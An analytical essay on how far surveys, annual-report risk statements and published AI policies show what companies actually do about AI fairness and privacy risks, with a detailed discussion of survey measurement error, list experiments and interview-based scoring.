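Enforcement may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. If companies post more audits online over the next year, the most likely reason will be fear of penalties, and the increase won't necessarily mean that managers care more about bias.

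### Risk statements in annual reports

Public companies in the United States file an annual report, Form 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which includes a section on risks to the business. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analysed more than 30,000 of these filings and found that over 43 percent of firms now mention AI risks. Among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, the share with AI disclosures rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, according to Thomson Reuters.

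Legal and competitive risks come up most often in the 10-K study, and bias, AI-enabled cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI are also frequent subjects. Privacy is missing from the study's summary of common AI risks, but I doubt that annual reports are an exception to the usual order. Companies warned investors about data protection law long before they wrote about AI, and a search for AI risks could miss those warnings or count them as legal risk.

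Legal caution inflates the number of warnings. Shareholders may sue if a company's share price falls after a problem it never mentioned, and adding a warning costs almost nothing. American securities law also gives companies some protection for forecasts accompanied by meaningful cautionary statements. Lawyers therefore have reason to list a risk whether or not anyone at the company has looked into it, and to copy wording from competitors' filings. The 10-K study found that many of the statements were vague and relied on boilerplate.

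The same caution makes the warnings less informative. A company that has tested its loan model and found a racial gap has more to lose from a specific statement than one that has never tested, so both may publish the same sentence saying that AI "could" produce biased results.

Companies' warnings about AI risks have increased much faster than their reported work on them. In the S&P 500, AI disclosures became six times as common in two years. In McKinsey's general survey, the share of respondents at companies using AI who reported work on fairness rose from 17 percent in 2022 to 21 percent in 2025. The comparison is rough because the companies and subjects differ. Wider use of AI can explain part of the increase in warnings, but the share of McKinsey's respondents whose companies used AI less than doubled over the same three years. Lawyers responding to each other and to the SEC probably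 account for much of the rest.

A company's 10-K annual report covers risks to shareholders, so a wrongly rejected job applicant is relevant there only if the rejection leads to a lawsuit, a fine or bad publicity.

The Bank of England could check whether the firms that rated data bias as a serious risk in its survey also described it that way to investors in their annual reports.

### Published AI policies

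Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The foundation's AI Company Data Initiative chose mainly large companies, with more from sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers, and aimed for about 40 percent from emerging markets. A language model read each company's public documents and filled in a questionnaire using only explicit statements. Staff spot-checked at least a tenth of the sample. When a company's documents did not answer a question or were ambiguous, the researchers recorded "insufficient information".

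Companies could also correct and add to their own entries. Those additions are a kind of survey answer and are open to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one's company look good.

Nearly 44 percent of the companies publicly described an AI strategy and 40 percent reported oversight by the board or a committee. Only 12.4 percent reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and 13 percent said they followed a formal AI governance framework. (The report also gives 28.7 percent for frameworks in one place. That is probably a copying error, because the same number appears later as the answer to a different question, and the text beside it describes nearly nine in ten companies as following no framework.)

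#### Rules that specialists cite and companies do not

McKinsey's specialist survey asked which rules influence companies' decisions about responsible AI. The next table compares the second wave's answers with the share of the 2,972 companies that publicly say they follow the same rules, calculated from the 13 percent that follow any framework.

| Rule | Specialists who call it an influence | Companies that publicly follow it |
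|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 43% | about 7% |
| ISO/IEC standards on AI | 36% | about 1% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 33% | about 2% |

A rule can influence a company that doesn't claim to follow it, and the specialists probably work at better-governed companies than most. Those differences could explain much of the gap. But the gap is very wide, so either companies do a lot of governance work that they never publish, or specialists describe their companies generously. These two sources don't show which explanation is right.

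#### Privacy and fairness

Seventy-two percent of the companies did not report any assessment of their AI's impact. Among the rest, data protection was the most common subject. The foundation and UNESCO report figures of 18 percent for data protection assessments, 14.5 percent for privacy and 7 percent for human rights, their closest category to fairness.

These figures seem more likely to be shares of all 2,972 companies than of the 836 that reported an assessment, though this is unclear. If the base were 836, the figures for data protection, privacy, human rights and the environment (11 percent) would add up to about half of those companies. The other half would then have assessed something else, which is hard to reconcile with the report's description of data and privacy as the most common focus.

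On either base, companies reported privacy assessments about twice as often as human rights assessments, and data protection assessments about two and a half times as often. Those ratios are close to McKinsey's ratio of privacy work to fairness work, but the categories are far from equivalent. A human rights assessment can cover much besides discrimination, and a company may examine bias as part of a data protection assessment. Many companies also have a legal reason to produce a data protection assessment, because the GDPR requires one when a company's use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. In the specialist survey, 22 percent reported mitigating fairness risks, but a bias test leaves no public record unless the company publishes it.

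The records also support the suggestion from job advertisements that privacy staff are taking on AI. Thirty-one percent of the companies had a team or other resource for AI governance. Within that group, the most common answer was the data protection officer, at 11 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for an AI ethics committee, apparently on the same base.

#### Regional differences

Regions rank differently in surveys than in published policies. Asian companies published the least about protecting workers from AI-related harms such as surveillance and algorithmic bias. Of 1,279 companies, 7 percent disclosed any measures, according to Eco-Business' *Asia demonstrates least transparency on AI safeguards for workers*. But the Asia-Pacific group had the highest maturity score in McKinsey's specialist survey, and more respondents in Asia than in North America called fairness a relevant risk in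 the Stanford and Accenture survey.

Asian companies may do more than they publish, or Asian respondents may rate their companies more generously. The samples also differ, since the specialist survey leaves out China. Regulation seems to affect how much companies publish, too. Thomson Reuters says regulatory pressure is why companies in Europe, the Middle East and Africa lead on AI governance. In an analysis of 1,000 companies, it found that only 38 percent of the American ones had published an AI policy.

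### Companies that build AI models

Developers of large AI models have a shared way to report on bias: BBQ, a set of test questions from 2021 that measures whether a model relies on stereotypes. A typical question might mention a young man and an old man at a bank and ask which of them struggled with the app. Unless the text gives the answer, the model should reply that it can't tell.

Stanford HAI checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models from 2025 on nine tests of general ability and nine tests related to responsible AI. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible results on general ability, but five of the 63 on responsible AI. At most two of the seven models had a published BBQ result.

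This doesn't show that developers ignore bias. Stanford HAI points out that they test their models internally but rarely publish the results in a form that outsiders can compare. Fairness is also harder to score than mathematics, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may be wrong for a medical one. BBQ scores let a buyer compare two models before building on one of them, but a good score would not show that a bank's loan model treats applicants equally.

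Buyers have reason to want that comparison, since most respondents in the Stanford and Accenture survey expected developers to mitigate the risks. When a manager leaves fairness to the supplier, the supplier usually has not published any fairness test results, and may not have any.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. Its average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The main gaps concern training data, computing resources and the effects of models after release. A company that buys a model without information on its training data is unlikely to notice that some groups hardly appear in that data. Stanford HAI takes the fall as a sign that AI companies became less transparent, though a change in the companies scored or in the checklist could also move the average. A developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing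 would still score badly.

Selective reporting can also hide trade-offs. Stanford HAI cites research in which changes that improved a model's privacy made it less fair. A developer that made such changes but published only its privacy results would leave out the loss of fairness.

Zweifel-Keegan observes in *A view from DC* that the AI Index relies heavily on incident reports because so few test results are published. The AI Incident Database, which collects cases mainly from news coverage, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of organisations in the specialist survey that reported an AI incident stayed at 8 percent. The two trends are compatible, because many of the database's cases are not failures a manager would report. Of the three examples Stanford HAI describes, one is a chatbot's antisemitic posts. In the other two, criminals used AI to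 impersonate an actor and to copy a bankrupt retailer's website.

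## How far companies' answers about themselves can be trusted

Survey firms don't identify the companies behind their answers, so nobody has measured directly how often managers misreport their employers' work on AI risks. Researchers have measured the same kinds of error in surveys on other subjects, including factory management and accounting fraud. Their results suggest that a figure such as the 21 percent who reported work on fairness in 2025 could be wrong by several points in either direction. A change of 4 or 5 points between years may not reflect any change in what companies do. Such errors are much less likely to explain why more respondents report work on privacy than on fairness.

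### One manager answering for a whole company

In 2011 the US Census Bureau accidentally tested how much an answer depends on who gives it. It had sent factories a compulsory questionnaire about their management, and a mistake in merging electronic and paper records led it to send reminders to some that had already replied. At about 500 plants, a different person then filled in the form. For example, a plant manager and a financial controller answered the same questions independently within three months.

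Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, compared the two sets of answers. The questionnaire had 16 questions on matters such as how often a plant tracked its performance and how it promoted people, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score per plant. The correlation between the two respondents' scores was 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation at all. If the two people's errors are independent, that number is also the share of the variation between plants that is real:

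real variation ÷ (real variation + error) = 0.55

The other 45 percent of the variation was error. In an earlier international survey that re-interviewed some firms, the figure was 49 percent.

Managers' answers about AI risks are probably less reliable than plant managers' answers about how their plants are run. Averaging the 16 questions in the plant survey cancels out some mistakes, while McKinsey asks only one question about whether the company is working on fairness. Plant managers also see every day how the plant tracks its output, but most managers would have to ask whether an engineer has compared a model's error rates across ethnic groups. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* reports that earlier work had found single informants less reliable on complex matters, yet many fields still depend on them.

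When few companies do something, managers' honest mistakes can make a survey overstate how common it is. Suppose 150 of 1,000 companies really work on fairness, and one manager in ten gets the answer wrong whatever the truth is. Then 15 of the 150 wrongly say no, and 85 of the other 850 wrongly say yes, so the survey shows 22 percent instead of 15. On a tick list, however, a manager who doesn't know will probably leave the box empty, so the survey misses real work, as it would have with the product managers who had never heard of their employers' ethics teams. No published data show which effect is larger.

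A single answer about "the company" also describes all of it only if its parts behave alike. Bloom and colleagues found that about 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm. In firms with 150 plants or more, the parent firm explained only about 35 percent of the variation. If one division of a bank tests its loan model for bias and another never checks its recruitment software, two managers there could give opposite but correct answers.

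Answers may also depend on the respondent's rank. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 31 percent of executives and senior managers said that using AI at work had affected them badly in some way, such as by causing stress or mental fatigue, compared with 47 percent of middle managers and junior staff. Their jobs differ, so both figures may be accurate. But Tinkoff and colleagues did not publish the risk answers by rank, so outsiders can't see whether executives also rate their company's controls more favorably than lower-ranking staff do.

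Survey answers that contain errors can still be informative. Census Bureau business records show that plants with higher management scores in the factory survey were less likely to close over the following five years. When Bloom and colleagues used the duplicate answers to correct for error, the estimated link between management and productivity roughly doubled, so the errors had made the link look weaker than it was.

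That is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between groups of companies, but less so for McKinsey's high performers, because the same person reports both a company's profit from AI and its work on AI risks.

### Tick lists and yes/no questions

In surveys like McKinsey's, respondents pick risks from a list, and a busy person can stop after the obvious ones. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) tested how much this matters. In summer 2018, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,581 US adults about unpleasant things that had happened to them or their families. A random half ticked items on lists, while the other half had to say yes or no to each item.

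The yes/no questions gave a higher figure for all twelve items, by 8 points on average. Five of them show the range:

| Experience | Ticked on a list | Answered yes |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent overcharged by a mechanic or home repairer | 36% | 52% |
| Respondent denied cover by a health insurer | 13% | 19% |
| Respondent or family member lost a job and struggled to find another | 51% | 63% |
| Respondent or family member filed for bankruptcy | 27% | 37% |
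| Respondent or family member treated for addiction | 28% | 32% |

Lau and Kennedy conclude that the yes/no figures are more accurate, because people are more likely to hide a bankruptcy than to invent one. The items ranked in the same order in both formats, except that bankruptcy and addiction, which were one point apart on the tick list, swapped places.

If McKinsey's 2025 figures were too low by the same 8 points, the corrected figures would be 29 percent instead of 21 for work on fairness and 46 percent instead of 38 for work on privacy. Privacy would still be well ahead, though the ratio between them would fall from 1.8 to 1.6.

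It is less clear whether those points really are missing. The usual objection to yes/no questions is that some people say yes to whatever they are asked. Pew's researchers made that unlikely by asking about experiences that nobody gains by claiming. But a manager would like to claim that the company works on fairness, so a yes/no question could produce false yeses as well as true ones that managers would forget to tick on a list. For mitigation, the tick list may even be more accurate. The objection is weaker for relevance, because calling a risk relevant is less of a boast.

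Precise wording would help with both problems. Pew's respondents chose between answers that restated the fact being asked about, such as "Yes, has happened to me", rather than a bare "yes" or "no". A company survey could offer the answer "Yes, we tested at least one AI model for bias in the past year".

A less comforting result came from a September 2017 experiment that asked 4,867 adults which personal traits described them well. On a tick list, 44 percent chose "honor and duty are my core values". When asked about each trait separately, 78 percent did, and the item rose from fourth place to second. Lau and Kennedy could not say exactly why, but they cite earlier findings that question format affects answers about vague attitudes more than answers about concrete events. Whether a company considers a risk relevant is closer to a vague attitude than to a concrete event such as a bankruptcy,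 so companies' answers may also depend on the format.

Privacy's lead over fairness in McKinsey's surveys has ranged from 8 to 19 points, so a shift of 34 points on one item could in principle erase it. The best evidence that it would not is Deloitte's 2019 survey, where respondents rated every concern and the misuse of personal data still scored 4 points higher than ethics issues.

Question layout can also affect answers. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports no difference between tick-list and yes/no formats when both appeared as grids, but a series of separate yes/no questions produced more selections than a tick-list grid. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) concluded that the two formats are not interchangeable. A survey firm that redesigned its web page between waves could therefore accidentally produce an apparent trend.

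The order of the list can have a similar effect. In the traits question, 57 percent chose whichever item came first and 42 percent whichever came last. That was an extreme case. Across 21 Pew surveys, coming first added an average of 3 points in tick lists and nothing in yes/no questions. Shuffling the list for each respondent removes the problem, but McKinsey does not say whether it does this.

### Answers that make the company look good

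A manager may know that nobody at the company tests for bias and still tick fairness as a risk the company addresses. Asking again doesn't expose this social desirability bias, because the same manager will give the same answer. Researchers can avoid it with a list experiment, which hides each person's answer even from the people running the survey.

In a list experiment, researchers divide respondents into two groups at random. One group sees a few harmless statements, such as "I have children" and "I take the bus to work", and reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.1, the extra 0.2 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 20 percent of the second group counted it as true, though nobody can tell which respondents did.

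*Measuring the Prevalence of Earnings Manipulations* (Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg, 2025) surveyed nearly 1,000 executives at companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large US listed companies. Some executives answered direct questions about whether their firm had manipulated its earnings between 2018 and 2023, and others took part in the list experiment.

No executive admitted to accounting fraud when asked directly, but the estimate from the list experiment was 12.4 percent of firms. The other large difference was for changing operations to hit a short-term profit target at the expense of long-term value, where the figure was 18.0 percent on the direct question and 29.9 percent in the list experiment. For three other practices, such as deliberately obscuring bad news, the estimate from the list experiment was not meaningfully higher.

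Direct questions therefore failed completely on the most serious misconduct but seem to have worked reasonably well on some milder kinds. More than a quarter of the executives openly reported at least one form of manipulation. Cade and colleagues conclude that an ordinary survey can often give a credible minimum estimate of bad behaviour.

Managers gain nothing by falsely denying good behaviour, such as work on fairness. If overclaiming were the only error, the true share of companies working on fairness in 2025 would therefore be at most 21 percent. It could be higher if some managers forgot about the work or never knew of it.

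We can only guess how many managers overclaim. Failing to test a model for bias is rarely a crime, and McKinsey's respondents need not name their employer, so they have much less to hide than executives who know of fraud. But McKinsey's wording makes overclaiming easy. A manager who has only planned a meeting could tick "working to mitigate" without feeling dishonest. By contrast, the accounting researchers defined each practice precisely. Vandenberg explains in Gies College of Business' *Gies researcher uses novel approach to uncover prevalence of earnings manipulation* (2025) that this stops executives from using an ambiguous question to avoid an admission.

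There is less evidence on subjects closer to fairness. Boring and Delfgaauw (2024), in *Social desirability bias in attitudes towards sexism and DEI policies*, ran a list experiment with workers in five male-dominated industries in France and the United States. They found substantial bias in answers about sexism and diversity policies among both women and men, and the bias was larger among managers. Executive surveys mostly question managers, but the managers in this experiment were describing their own attitudes rather than their employer's conduct.

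The closest parallel is greenwashing, in which a company talks about protecting the environment without doing much. For *Measuring the Prevalence of Greenwashing*, Liu (2025) planned to question managers at about 1,000 firms between September 2025 and February 2026, asking some directly and giving others a double list experiment. Each person in the experiment answers two lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement, so every respondent contributes to the estimate. The study's registration describes the method but contains no results.

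Someone could do the same for AI, with "my company tested at least one AI model for bias last year" as the added statement. If more managers claimed this on a direct question than in the list experiment, the difference would be an estimate of how many overclaim.

The drawback is that the list method needs many more people. If the count of true statements typically varies by about 1 from person to person, two groups of 500 give an estimate with a margin of error of about 12 points. A direct question asked of the same 1,000 people has a margin of about 2.5 points. Cutting the list method's margin to 5 points would take about 3,000 people in each group, far more than McKinsey's whole survey.

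Recruiting executives is also slow. The accounting researchers got few replies by email and LinkedIn, so they mailed more than 7,500 padded envelopes, offering a signed confidentiality agreement and a donation to charity for each response. About 13 percent replied.

### How overclaiming can create a trend

Suppose that 15 percent of companies truly work to reduce fairness risks, and that 10 percent of the rest say they do when they don't. The survey adds the two groups together:

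15 + (0.10 × 85) = 23.5 percent

Now suppose that a year later the same 15 percent are doing the work, but only 5 percent of the rest overclaim:

15 + (0.05 × 85) = 19.3 percent

If fewer companies overclaimed, the published figure could fall by 4 points without any company changing what it does. Fairness mitigation fell by that much in the specialist survey, from 26 to 22 percent on the 2025 edition's figures. Overclaiming might fall over a year because managers learn what a bias test involves, a new law makes a false claim feel riskier, or American managers stop seeing "equity" as something to boast about. If overclaiming rose instead, the survey would show progress that had not happened.

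If companies overclaim at the same rate about privacy and fairness, a survey will make privacy's lead look smaller than it is. For example, if 30 percent of companies truly worked on privacy and 15 percent on fairness, and 10 percent of the rest falsely said they did in each case, the survey would show 37 percent for privacy and 23.5 percent for fairness. The ratio between them would fall from 2 to about 1.6.

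Overclaiming could explain privacy's whole lead over fairness only if managers exaggerated much more about privacy. If only 15 percent of companies truly worked on each risk in 2025, about 27 percent of the others would have had to overclaim on privacy, and only 7 percent on fairness, to produce the published 38 and 21 percent. Managers may well find it easier to exaggerate about privacy, since nearly every company has a privacy policy to point to, but a nearly fourfold difference seems unlikely. Job advertisements and published impact assessments, which don't depend on survey answers, also suggest that companies do more about privacy.

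### When new companies start using AI

McKinsey asks its risk questions of people at companies that use AI, and that group has grown greatly. Newcomers' answers can lower the average even if earlier respondents' views stay the same.

Suppose half of all companies use AI, and 24 percent of those call fairness a relevant risk. Then another 38 percent of companies start using AI, perhaps mostly for drafting emails, and only 10 percent of these call fairness relevant. The average for all users becomes:

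(50 × 24 + 38 × 10) ÷ 88 = 18 percent

The share of companies that recognise fairness as a risk has fallen by 6 percentage points among AI users. Among all companies it has risen from 12 percent to about 16, because some of the companies that recently started using AI recognise the risk. The fall among AI users therefore doesn't mean that companies are paying less attention to fairness.

The growth in the example matches McKinsey's own figures for use of AI, which rose from 50 percent in 2022 to 88 percent in 2025. Over that period the share reporting work on fairness rose from 17 to 21 percent. If one newcomer in ten was working on fairness in 2025, about 29 percent of the earlier users must have been doing so to produce that average, a rise of 12 points compared with the published 4. If the earlier users had stayed at 17 percent, about 26 percent of the newcomers would have to be working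 on fairness, a higher share than among companies with years more experience. That seems less likely, but a firm that began with a chatbot in 2024 may have written its AI policy before it bought anything.

These calculations treat McKinsey's respondents as a fixed set of companies, though the set changed and so did the definition of an AI user. They also assume that newcomers and earlier users differ in the way described.

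McKinsey could settle the matter by asking when each company began using AI and publishing the risk answers separately for early and late users. It could also reweight each new survey wave to match the mix of respondents in an earlier one.

The share of companies using AI rose only from 88 to 89 percent between 2025 and 2026, so companies new to AI are unlikely to explain the lack of progress on fairness that year.

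### The 552 people who answered twice

Tinkoff and colleagues defend the comparison between 2025 and 2026 by saying that the two samples were similar. They add that the 552 people who answered both times, about a third of the 2026 respondents, matched the whole sample.

Comparing repeat respondents with the full sample is a useful check that few consultancies report. If both show the same change, a difference in who volunteered for each survey probably didn't cause it. But McKinsey reported this comparison only for its findings on jobs, and repeat respondents could match the full sample on staff cuts but differ from it on fairness.

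The check also does not detect exaggeration. A manager who exaggerated in 2025 can do so again in 2026, and the two answers will match. People who volunteer for the survey twice may also be the most enthusiastic in the pool, so their agreement with other volunteers is weak evidence about managers who never joined.

The jobs findings show how far managers' expectations can differ from later events. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents at companies using AI expected it to reduce their company's workforce over the next year, but in 2026 only 14 percent reported that it had. Forecasting is harder than describing the present, but the answer "working to mitigate" is partly a forecast, because a respondent can count a project that has a budget and no results yet. If plans to reduce bias fail as often as those expectations did, many of the respondents who said yes were describing work that will never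 be applied to a model.

McKinsey could get a rough measure of how reliable the fairness answers are from data it already holds but hasn't published, by counting how many of the 552 people gave the same answer in both years. If 100 of them switched, half in each direction, the overall percentage wouldn't move. But companies rarely start and abandon a bias programme within a year, so many of the switches would probably be errors.

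### Interviews that produce a score

The World Management Survey avoids several of these problems by not letting managers rate themselves. Since 2002 its researchers, with some early help from McKinsey on the method, have covered more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals. A trained interviewer telephones a middle manager, senior enough to make decisions but close enough to daily work to know what happens, and asks open questions for about 45 minutes. The interviewer then scores the company from 1 to 5 on each of about 18 practices (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021, *World Management Survey at 18*).

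A World Management Survey interviewer asks how the plant monitors production, then which measures it uses, and then whether a visitor walking round the factory could tell how each person was doing. None of the questions suggests a good answer. The manager doesn't know that the interviewer is scoring the answers, and the interviewer usually knows nothing about the company beforehand. According to the survey's *Methodology*, a second person silently scores some calls for comparison, and interviewers also speak to another manager at a set number of organisations.

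On fairness, an interviewer could ask how the company would find out that a model worked worse for one group of customers, when it last looked, and what happened next. A company that had never looked would score 1, and one that regularly checked every model and had someone with the authority to stop a launch would score 5. The manager who ticked the box because of a planned meeting would have little to say in answer to the later questions.

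The method costs $300 to $500 per interview. Interviewing one manager at each of 1,500 companies would cost $450,000 to $750,000 and take more than 1,100 hours, and interviewing the second managers would add to both. The project also needs a supervisor for every five interviewers. The method's response rate of 40 to 50 percent is high for a survey of firms, but company lawyers might well tell managers to refuse a call about bias because they worry about creating evidence of it.

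Interviews don't remove every error either. The 49 percent error share came from this survey, so two managers at one firm often described it differently even to trained interviewers. Scoring also requires agreement on what good practice is. Scur and colleagues leave out pricing and innovation, among other things, because these are harder to place on a scale from worse to better. Fairness results would be hard to score for the same reason, since experts disagree about which error rates a company should equalise. It would be easier to score whether anybody checks the results and what they can do about them.

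Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2016), in *International data on measuring management practices*, found that open questions give better answers than closed ones but cost more. The Census Bureau's factory survey uses the cheaper closed questions, but they require more detail than a yes. One asks how often the plant tracked performance indicators, with answers from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". A survey on AI could similarly ask how often a company compares its main model's error rates across groups, with "never", "before launch", "once a year" and "after every update" as possible answers. Managers could still lie, but they would have to choose a specific false answer.

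A survey firm could also combine the two methods by running its usual online questionnaire, then interviewing 100 people who said their company was working on fairness and 100 who didn't. This would cost between $60,000 and $100,000 and let the firm estimate both how often managers report work that isn't being done and how often they fail to report work that is. With 100 people in each group, the margins of error would be up to about 10 points, which is wide but far better than having no estimate.

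### What a survey should publish

McKinsey's note on its 2026 research gives the survey dates, the number of respondents and countries, the share at companies with revenue above $1 billion, and the method of weighting. That isn't enough to check a figure on fairness. To make that possible, a survey firm would need to publish:

- the exact questions and answer options as respondents saw them, and whether it shuffled the order;
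- how it recruited people, how many it invited, and how many answered;
- how it screened out false or careless respondents;
- the base for every percentage, with the effective sample size after weighting;
- the share who answered "don't know";
- the risk answers by respondents' rank and role, by company size, and by how long the company has used AI;
- the answers of repeat respondents to each risk question;
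- every change in wording, options or definitions since the previous wave, next to the chart it affects.

Screening out bogus survey respondents is difficult to do well. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) reports tests on a 2024 poll of US adults. Trap questions and an automated screening service improved the data somewhat, but matching respondents to voter records did not reduce error. McKinsey's volunteers have less reason to cheat than people paid to answer polls, but without their employers' names, McKinsey can't easily confirm that they are managers.

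None of this is unusual in academic or official work. For the factory survey, Bloom and colleagues published the number of plants approached, response rates of 78 and 74 percent, a comparison between plants that replied and those that didn't, and a link to the full questionnaire. Approved researchers can apply to use the underlying answers. A consultancy would have to protect its respondents' identities, but it could still print its questions, as the Stanford and Accenture researchers did.
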